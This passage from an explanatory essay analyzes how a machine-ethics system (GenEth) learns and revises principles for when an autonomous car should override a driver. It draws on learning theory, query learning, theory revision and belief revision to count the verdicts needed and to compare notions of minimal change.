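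But some principles are far easier to learn. Suppose the correct principle ranks the duties strictly, with harm first, then collision, speed, lane and autonomy, and a higher duty always prevails over the lower ones. Five verdicts are then enough to settle every pair. The first must favor an action that is one step better on harm and as much worse as possible on everything else. The second must favor an action that is equal on harm, one step better on collision and as much worse as possible on the other three, and so on down the ranking. (Ross would have rejected the first verdict, since he thought that no duty always prevails.)

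In learning theory, the *teaching dimension* is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to teach the hardest concept in a class. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys this and several other measures of how many questions a learner needs. On the driving grid, even the most helpful teacher would need at least 712 verdicts to teach the hardest principles, though only five to teach a strict ranking.

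### Approximately right

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a less demanding goal, which became known as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner receives random examples and must produce a theory whose error rate is at most some chosen number ε ("approximately correct"), with a probability of at least 1 − δ ("probably"). The number of examples it needs may grow only moderately as ε and δ shrink. Muggleton and De Raedt consider this more realistic than identification in the limit, which reveals little about how fast a learner improves.

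*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) shows how much harder it can be to identify a concept exactly than to approximate it. Suppose the learner has to find one secret string of *n* zeros and ones. If it can only propose a string and be told whether it is right, it may need 2ⁿ − 1 guesses, over a million when *n* is 20. A few hundred random examples are enough for 90 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence, because the secret string will probably appear among them if it is common, and a wrong guess hardly affects the error rate if it is rare.

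An ethical principle could likewise be accurate without being exactly right. If 20 profiles accounted for 95 percent of a car's choices, a principle that gave correct verdicts on those 20 would have an error rate of at most 5 percent, even if it got every other choice wrong. If the choices were spread evenly over the 712 independent pairs and the verdicts followed no pattern, the learner would need verdicts on about 1,150 randomly drawn pairs to reduce its expected error rate to 10 percent.

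A PAC guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training cases, with the same frequencies. GenEth's six driving cases each illustrate a different kind of problem and are not a random sample. The guarantee would require something like a random selection from recorded trips. Even that selection might go out of date, because drivers may behave differently once they expect the car to step in.

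An error rate also gives every mistake the same weight. A principle that is right in 99 percent of cases could still be wrong in every case where a driver swerves to avoid a person.

### Questions an ethicist could answer

Angluin studied learners that ask questions instead of waiting for examples. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether the correct theory accepts a particular case. In an *equivalence query*, the learner asks whether its whole theory is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a case that the theory gets wrong.

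An ethicist can answer many membership queries, since each one requires an ordinary verdict. But the program's query specifies a profile, and someone has to find a situation that fits it, which can be difficult. For example, it is hard even to imagine a car that avoids a collision slightly better while doing as badly as possible on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm. Angluin raises the same problem for a program that learns to recognize tumors, which might have to produce a realistic X-ray with exactly the features in its query.

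She suggests that more general questions, such as whether every case of a certain kind belongs to the concept, may sometimes be easier. In GenEth's language, such questions don't avoid the difficulty. A clause such as "harm ≥ 1" is correct exactly when the principle should accept the lowest profile that satisfies the clause, because every other profile that satisfies it is at least as good on every duty. An ethicist who approves the clause therefore also approves its most extreme case, perhaps without having considered it.

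Equivalence queries are harder to answer. An ethicist can often answer "no," since much of moral philosophy consists of finding counterexamples to principles. But answering "yes" requires knowing that no counterexample exists, and philosophers have kept finding new ones to principles that once looked sound.

The combination of both kinds of question is powerful. Angluin proved that a learner can use them to identify any *monotone DNF formula*, a list of alternatives made of yes-or-no conditions with no "not." GenEth's principles are the same kind of formula with numbers in place of yes and no, so her method carries over with little change:

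1. Start with the principle that rejects everything, and ask whether it is correct.
2. If not, take the counterexample, which is a profile that the principle should accept.
3. Lower its differentials, one duty at a time, as far as the ethicist will still accept the result.
4. Add a clause with the resulting numbers as its lower bounds, and ask again.

Each round finds one clause of the correct principle. On the driving grid, step 3 takes at most 18 membership queries if the program halves the range each time. A principle with five clauses, such as the strict ranking of duties, therefore takes at most 90 membership queries and six equivalence queries.

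The method is fast only if the correct principle is short. A principle that adds up the five differentials and accepts any total of at least zero needs 1,425 clauses in GenEth's language, one for each zero-sum profile. Equivalence queries don't remove the bound of 712 either, because an unhelpful critic could always choose a counterexample that decides only one of the independent pairs.

Critics have to name a case that the principle gets wrong. Angluin showed that if the answer to an equivalence query is "no" without a counterexample, learning can take exponentially many queries. For formulas with 20 variables and 11 alternatives, the learner may need 1,023. An ethicist who tells a programmer only that a principle is "too simplistic" may be right, but gives very little help in revising it.

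For experts who can't answer equivalence queries, Angluin proposes random testing. The learner draws random cases, asks for verdicts and treats the first disagreement as the counterexample, or accepts the theory if there is none. To be 95 percent confident that the final error rate is at most 10 percent, the learner needs 36 cases for its first test, 42 for the second and 49 for the third. The tests get longer because each one is another chance for a bad theory to pass. Six tests would take at most 312 verdicts. Random testing gives a PAC guarantee instead of an exact one, under the same assumption about future cases.

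### When the list of duties keeps growing

These counts assume a fixed list of duties, but GenEth's list can grow. Adding a duty for consent to risk, with differentials from −2 to 2, raises the number of zero-sum profiles from 1,425 to 6,881 and the number of verdicts that don't constrain one another from 712 to 3,440.

Revision still converges if the ethicist adds only finitely many duties. After the last addition, the language is fixed and finite, so the earlier argument applies again, provided that the ethicist has scored the old cases correctly on the new duties. The additions must end if the correct principle needs only finitely many duties, the ethicist adds a duty only when no principle in the current language fits the verdicts, and continued additions would eventually include every duty that might matter. Once the language includes all the duties that the correct principle needs,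 no correct verdict can force another addition.

If the learner can add duties without limit, it may never converge. New technology might keep raising considerations that no earlier duty covers, so every finite list of duties would eventually give a wrong answer.

The learner can also fail to settle even when a correct principle is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. After seeing only green emeralds, one learner could conclude that all emeralds are green. Another could conclude that they are all grue, with a date just after the latest observation, and move the date forward each time another green emerald appears. Both learners fit every observation, but if all emeralds are green, the second never reaches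 the truth. GenEth would fail to settle in the same way if an ethicist kept inventing duties to allow for exceptions that no verdict had required.

An ethicist who invents a special feature for every contrary verdict can protect a false principle forever. In the encyclopedia's example, a learner chooses between the hypotheses that all but finitely many swans are white and that all but finitely many are black. No finite number of observations contradicts either one. A learner that begins with the first and explains away each black swan as an exception will never give it up, even if every swan from then on is black. The encyclopedia's solution is to switch hypotheses when more than 70 percent of the swans observed so far have the other color. An ethical learner could use a similar limit and look for a different principle when too many verdicts depend on features that the ethicist added to save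 the old one.

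## Whether revision changes as little as possible

A learner that has to revise its principle can try to change as little as possible, which could mean making the fewest edits to the text, changing the fewest answers, or giving up the fewest beliefs. According to *Belief Revision*, a critique of theories about how people and programs should change their minds, these theories all aim for minimal change but differ on what counts as minimal. In the driving example, the repair with the fewest edits is not the one that changes the fewest answers.

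### Counting edits

FORTE is designed to make few edits, but Richards and Mooney could not guarantee that it makes the fewest. It breaks ties by choosing the smaller theory, which isn't always the one closer to the original.

In 1993 Wogulis and Pazzani, in *A Methodology for Evaluating Theory Revision Systems*, proposed measuring the distance between a revised theory and the original as the smallest number of conditions that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Under the detailed rules in Wogulis's dissertation, one old clause can be the source of several new ones, and copying it does not count as an edit. Deleting a clause counts as one edit for each condition and one for its conclusion.

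In his example, the old theory has the clauses "*p* if *t*, *a*, *m* and *e*" and "*p* if *x*." The new one has "*p* if *t*, *i*, *m* and *e*" and "*p* if *t*, *o*, *m* and *e*." Replacing *a* with *i* in one copy of the first clause and with *o* in another takes two edits, and deleting the second clause takes two more, so the distance is 4.

Two theories can be a short distance apart and still disagree. "Even and greater than 0" is one edit away from "even and less than 0," and no number satisfies both. Two definitions of the positive even numbers can also be far apart in wording and agree on every number. Wogulis therefore recommends reporting distance alongside accuracy. His own system, A3, uses both to choose repairs, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest repair either.

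The same measure can be applied to Anderson and Anderson's driving principles if a changed bound counts as one replaced condition. They give no principle for the stage between Cases 5 and 6, so the last row covers both verdicts.

| New verdicts | Edits in GenEth's new principle | Fewest edits that would fit the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Case 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Case 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cases 5 and 6 | 5 | 4 |

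GenEth discards its principle at every step, yet its first three results stay as close as possible to the old text, though nothing in the method ensures this. In the last step, GenEth's new principle differs from the old one by five edits: the long clause gains a bound on speed and a higher bound on harm (two edits), "harm ≥ 1" is added (one edit), and the clause "speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1" is added (two edits). The FORTE-style repair needs only four edits because its new speed clause has a single condition, "speed ≥ 3."

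Any principle that fits all six verdicts is at least four edits away from the old one. A clause that accepts Case 1 and no negative case needs bounds on lane, autonomy and speed, and a bound of at least −1 on harm. The closest old clause has no bound on speed and too low a bound on harm, so it needs two edits. Cases 1, 5 and 6 each need a separate clause, and no old clause accepts Case 5 or Case 6, so those two cases each take at least one more edit.

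Counting edits doesn't pick out a single repair, though. Exactly 64 principles fit the verdicts with four edits, because some bounds can take several values and the learner can either keep the collision clause or overwrite it. None of the 64 would take control from the driver who is mildly speeding, since they all require a speed differential of at least 3 for that.

Finding the smallest repair gets much harder as the number of cases grows, because the learner has to decide which positive cases will share a clause. Six cases can be grouped in 203 ways, and 20 cases in more than 50 trillion.

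Russell Greiner studied the related question of how hard it is to find the most accurate revision. His 1999 paper, *The complexity of theory revision*, analyzes systems that add and delete parts of a theory to fit the known answers to a set of questions. In his online summary, *Theory Revision*, he concludes that the results justify the standard practice of improving a theory step by step until no single edit helps.

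A second paper, Greiner's *The Complexity of Revising Logic Programs* (1999), covers programs that use "not" or in which the order of the rules matters. Greiner proves that finding the best order is intractable. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no fast method can even guarantee an accuracy within a factor of *n*^γ of the best, where *n* is the number of rules and γ is some positive constant. He proves similar results for choosing which rules to add or delete. These results don't apply to GenEth's principles, because they have no "not" and the order of their clauses doesn't matter.

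### Counting changed answers

A driver never reads the clauses and notices only what the car does. To the driver, the smallest repair is the one that changes the answer for the fewest profiles, whether from accept to reject or the reverse.

The version space determines the minimum number of answers that a revision must change. The four-case principle is wrong on 497 of the 3,290 profiles that the six verdicts settle, so every principle that fits the verdicts must change those 497 answers. At least one such principle keeps all the others. It accepts every profile that *S* accepts, and every profile that both *G* and the four-case principle accept. This set of profiles is still upward-closed, so GenEth's language can express it.

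| New principle | Edits | Newly accepted | Newly rejected | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEth's | 5 | 1,540 | 960 | 2,500 |
| FORTE-style repair | 4 | 1,690 | 640 | 2,330 |
| Fewest changed answers | 12 | 17 | 480 | 497 |

Each of the 64 four-edit repairs changes at least 1,955 answers, almost four times the minimum possible. A short clause such as "harm ≥ 1" takes one edit but accepts a large part of the grid.

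*Minimal belief change, Pareto-optimality and logical consequence* (Schulte, 2002) compares principles of minimal change within decision theory. A change is Pareto-optimal if no alternative gives up less without adding more, or adds less without giving up more. GenEth's principle gives up more old acceptances than the FORTE-style repair but adds fewer new ones, so neither is better on both counts. The third principle gives up fewer old acceptances and adds fewer new ones than either of them.

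The third principle is much harder to read, with seven clauses and 21 conditions. It does keep the answer that the FORTE-style repair lost, which is to leave the driver alone on the fast trip to the hospital. But it generalizes very little from Case 6. If the danger to the person ahead is one point lower than in that case, its answer is still to leave the driver alone, while the choice is a tie under the other two principles.

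The clause "collision ≥ 1" in GenEth's six-case principle shows the same difference between changing the text and changing the answers. It is redundant because no verdict requires it, but it is the only clause that accepts 2,092 of the profiles. Deleting it would shorten the principle and change the answer for each of those profiles.

GenEth changed 2,500 answers, and no verdict required 2,003 of those changes. The program fits its principle to its cases but does not try to preserve the old principle.

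### Giving up as few beliefs as possible

Philosophers usually ask about beliefs instead of clauses. The standard theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats a person's beliefs as a set of statements that includes everything the statements imply. Removing a belief from the set is called *contraction*, and AGM requires six things of it:

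- **Closure:** the remaining beliefs still include everything they imply.
- **Inclusion:** no new beliefs appear.
- **Vacuity:** if the person never held the belief, nothing changes.
- **Success:** the belief is gone, unless it is a truth of logic.
- **Preservation:** removing two logically equivalent statements has the same result.
- **Recovery:** adding the belief back restores everything that the person gave up.

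Only the recovery condition limits how many beliefs are lost. Without it, a person who had to give up one belief could satisfy the other five conditions by giving up everything except the truths of logic.

Stephen Muggleton and Michael Bain proposed that a learner should specialize its theory as little as logic allows, keeping as many of the theory's consequences as it can. Wrobel's *On the proper definition of minimality in specialization and theory revision* (1993) uses results about AGM to argue that this is the wrong goal. Suppose a program believes that Ann made a promise and that everyone who makes a promise has an obligation, so it also believes that Ann has an obligation. Then it learns that Ann made no promise.

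One problem is that the program may keep the belief that Ann has an obligation, even though her promise was the only reason for it. The smallest specialization removes as few consequences as possible, regardless of which beliefs supported which.

A stranger problem is that the smallest revision leaves the program with an answer to every question. Suppose it must retract "Ann promised." That statement implied both "Ann promised or it is raining" and "Ann promised or it is not raining." The program can't keep both, since together they imply that Ann promised, so the smallest specialization keeps one. When "Ann did not promise" is added, the program concludes that it is raining if it kept the first statement, or that it is not if it kept the second, with no evidence about the weather. Wrobel, following Gärdenfors, calls such a program a *besserwisser*, German for know-it-all.

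The result is also difficult to use in practice because it is an infinite set of consequences, and in general nobody can determine whether a finite list of rules would express it.

Wrobel's alternative revises the rules and facts that someone wrote down. The revised theory may contain only old statements and more specific versions of them. If the program learns that Ann has no obligation, it can keep the rule with an exception for Ann, or it can give up the belief that she promised and keep only the weaker statement that if she has an obligation, she promised. Keeping this weaker statement satisfies recovery, because the belief that she promised returns if the program later learns that she does have an obligation.

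GenEth's principles avoid the problems that Wrobel found because the grid is finite and the language can't express beliefs like "Ann promised or it is raining." The closest equivalent to his repair would keep the faulty clause about autonomy and add exceptions for the profiles that Cases 5 and 6 refute. The 497-answer principle does this by splitting the clause into three. Wrobel knew that exceptions could accumulate, and his system lets the user limit their number. Beyond that limit, the system looks for a proper condition to replace the list.

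GenEth also offers something similar to recovery. If an ethicist withdraws the verdicts in Cases 5 and 6, relearning from the other four cases brings back the four-case principle. The FORTE-style repair still fits the four remaining verdicts, so FORTE would not undo it.

Wrobel's conditions apply only to making a theory more specific. Wrobel left open whether a single theory of minimal change could also cover making one more general. Case 5 required both, because the driving principle had to become more specific in one place and more general in another.

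### The value of a nearly correct start

If the old principle is almost right, starting from it should reduce the number of verdicts the learner needs. Mooney analyzed this in 1995 within the PAC framework. The University of Texas at Austin Machine Learning Research Group's *Publications* gives his result for theories without variables. The best possible reviser needs a number of random examples on the order of

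(ln(1/δ) + *d* ln(*s*₀ + *d* + *n*)) / ε.

Here *d* is the number of edits between the initial theory and the correct one, *s*₀ is the size of the initial theory, *n* is the number of observable features, ε is the tolerated error rate and δ is the tolerated chance of failure. The number of examples grows roughly in proportion to *d*, but only logarithmically with *s*₀ and *n*.

GenEth's principles fit this analysis if each possible condition, such as "harm ≥ 1," is treated as a yes-or-no feature. The driving grid has 32 such features, and the four-case principle has five conditions. For an error rate of 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, and leaving out an unstated constant factor, the formula would give about 180 random verdicts if the correct principle were four edits away and about 840 if it were 20 edits away, both far above six.

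A learner that can ask questions does better. Goldsmith, Sloan and Turán (2002), in *Theory Revision with Queries*, look for methods in which the number of questions depends mainly on the distance to the correct theory. The later overview by Goldsmith, Sloan and colleagues, in *Theory revision with queries*, includes a simple method for a theory with one clause:

1. Propose the old clause and ask whether it is correct.
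2. If the answer is a case that the clause wrongly rejects, delete the conditions that the case fails.
3. If the answer is a case that the clause wrongly accepts, a condition is missing. Improve the case step by step until the verdict changes from "reject" to "accept." The step that changes the verdict reveals the missing condition.
4. Propose the new clause and repeat.

On the driving grid, step 3 takes at most five questions if the learner halves the range each time. The learner therefore needs at most six questions for each wrong or missing condition, including the question that exposed it.

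With several clauses, the learner must also work out which one is wrong. For a theory with *m* clauses, *n* possible conditions and *d* edits to make, Goldsmith and colleagues' method needs on the order of *m*³ *d* log *n* questions. For five clauses and 32 conditions, that is 625 questions per edit, before any constant factor. Angluin's method learns a five-clause driving principle from scratch in at most 96 questions, so this guarantee gives no reason to start from the old principle. If the only errors are unnecessary conditions or clauses, the bound falls to the order of *md* + *m*², or 30 questions for a single edit.

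Neither bound covers the repair after Cases 5 and 6, because the six verdicts need at least four clauses, the old principle has three, and the learner in these results can't add a new one. Goldsmith and colleagues list allowing new clauses as an open problem. Their method might also generate a query about a case in which "harm ≥ 2" holds and "harm ≥ 1" doesn't, a combination no profile can satisfy.

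Some theories are hard to revise even when only one condition is wrong. Goldsmith and colleagues construct such a theory with *n* clauses. Even if the learner knows that exactly one of *n* particular conditions should be deleted, it may need *n* − 1 questions to find it, because each question can test only one clause.

They also describe a method that never disturbs the correct parts of an old theory. It applies to principles whose clauses have one condition each, such as "lane ≥ 1 or collision ≥ 1." Conditions in the old principle start with a weight of *n* and all others with 1. The program accepts a profile if the weights of the conditions it satisfies add up to at least *n*. When the program wrongly rejects a profile, it doubles the weights of the conditions that profile satisfies, and when it wrongly accepts one, it halves them. If a condition belongs in both the old and the correct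 principle, the program correctly accepts every profile that satisfies it, so its weight never changes. If the correct principle were "lane ≥ 1 or harm ≥ 1," the program would make at most 19 mistakes on the driving grid. But while it was learning, it would act on a weighted sum, which is harder to explain than a list of clauses.

### When changing too little prevents learning

Making only small changes can also keep a learner from ever reaching the truth. In the late 1990s Kevin Kelly compared methods of belief revision by what they could eventually learn, and found that some of the most conservative ones failed on simple problems. He called the defect "inductive amnesia" because these methods could learn to predict the future only by forgetting the past.

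The clearest case is *minimal revision*, which Craig Boutilier introduced. The learner ranks all the hypotheses by plausibility. When a new fact arrives, it moves the most plausible hypothesis that fits the fact to the top and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged.

Suppose a learner must work out whether an ethicist's verdicts depend on harm alone, on autonomy alone, or on both. Some verdicts reveal a concern for harm and others a concern for autonomy. If only harm matters, the learner will never see a verdict that reveals a concern for autonomy, so it can settle on "harm alone" only if it ranks that hypothesis above "both" from the start. The same goes for "autonomy alone."

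But suppose that both duties matter. A verdict about harm moves "harm alone" to the top, and a verdict about autonomy then moves "autonomy alone" to the top. The learner can alternate between them forever without reaching "both." *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) uses an abstract version of this example, in which no initial ranking works for all three hypotheses.

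Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets showed that two less conservative methods avoid the problem. *Conditioning* eliminates every hypothesis that conflicts with the new fact. *Lexicographic revision* keeps every hypothesis but ranks all those that fit the fact above all those that don't. After one verdict of each kind, either method ranks "both" first. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (2023) restates their theorem that these two methods can learn anything that any method can learn, given a suitable initial ranking, while minimal revision can't.

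GenEth, Shapiro's system and candidate elimination all resemble conditioning, because they require a theory to fit every verdict so far. A learner of this kind can safely prefer the smallest repair, since it can't return to a theory that an old verdict refuted. Minimal revision can return to a refuted theory because it uses only the latest fact and the current ranking.

Baccini and colleagues also found that minimal revision succeeds in settings like GenEth's, with finitely many hypotheses and both positive and negative data. But their proof starts with a ranking in which all hypotheses are equally plausible, so there is no old principle to preserve.

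A favorite hypothesis can keep a learner from reaching the right answers, even with only two yes-or-no questions. Suppose the right answers are "yes" and "no," and the learner's favorite hypothesis is "yes" to both, with the other three tied behind it. The ethicist answers the first question once, and the learner changes nothing because its favorite already fits. The ethicist then repeatedly answers "no" to the second question, and the two hypotheses that fit this answer tie for first place. One says "yes" to the first question and the other says "no," so the learner remains undecided about the first question even though the ethicist has already answered it.

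Baccini and colleagues show that minimal revision can fail even if the ethicist gives only finitely many mistaken verdicts and later corrects each one. Conditioning fails too, since a single mistake can rule out the truth for good, but lexicographic revision still succeeds. GenEth avoids the problem by relearning the principle once the ethicist has edited the mistaken case.

### Whether an old principle deserves deference

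The case for small repairs comes from expert systems. Wogulis imagines an employee who takes over a colleague's program, which has worked well for a long time but then gets one problem wrong. Rebuilding it from scratch would throw away everything the colleague had put into it. Experts also find a slightly changed theory easier to understand, and may distrust a program whose theory changes drastically whenever someone adds or removes a few examples.

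The first of these reasons has little force for GenEth. The colleague's program contained knowledge that appeared in no list of examples, but GenEth's old principle reflects only its cases and the way the search works. The four-case principle leaves the mildly speeding driver alone because the verdicts had not yet required its clauses to include a bound on speed, so there is little reason to preserve that answer. The reason has more force if ethicists wrote the old principle themselves or examined it closely before approving it, since the text then records their judgment of the principle as well as the verdicts on the cases.

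Predictability is a better reason, because people who drive the car learn what it will do and rely on it, and an unannounced change could surprise them at a dangerous moment. If the manufacturer has told customers how the car behaves, Ross's duty of fidelity also counts against changing it. But these are reasons to preserve the car's answers, especially in situations that occur on roads, not to minimize the number of edits. The number of edits matters more to an engineer or regulator who has to review the text again after each revision.

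Sometimes an old principle isn't worth preserving. Around 1960, a program learning from American doctors would have learned to withhold cancer diagnoses. If the doctors later judged that one patient who had asked directly should hear the truth, the smallest repair would add an exception for patients who ask. The program would still withhold the diagnosis from everyone else, even if the new judgment showed that the doctors no longer accepted the reason for withholding. None of the three measures accounts for such reasons. Wogulis acknowledges a similar problem in science, where a paradigm shift may require replacing a whole theory, but he doesn't say how a program could recognize one.

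An ethicist can consider the old principle's answers without being bound by them. Before GenEth's six-case principle is used in a car, a program could list the 2,003 changed answers that no verdict required and pick out the situations that drivers encounter. The ethicist could then judge those situations directly, including the one with the mildly speeding driver. Any old answers the ethicist endorses would become cases, and every later principle would have to be consistent with them.
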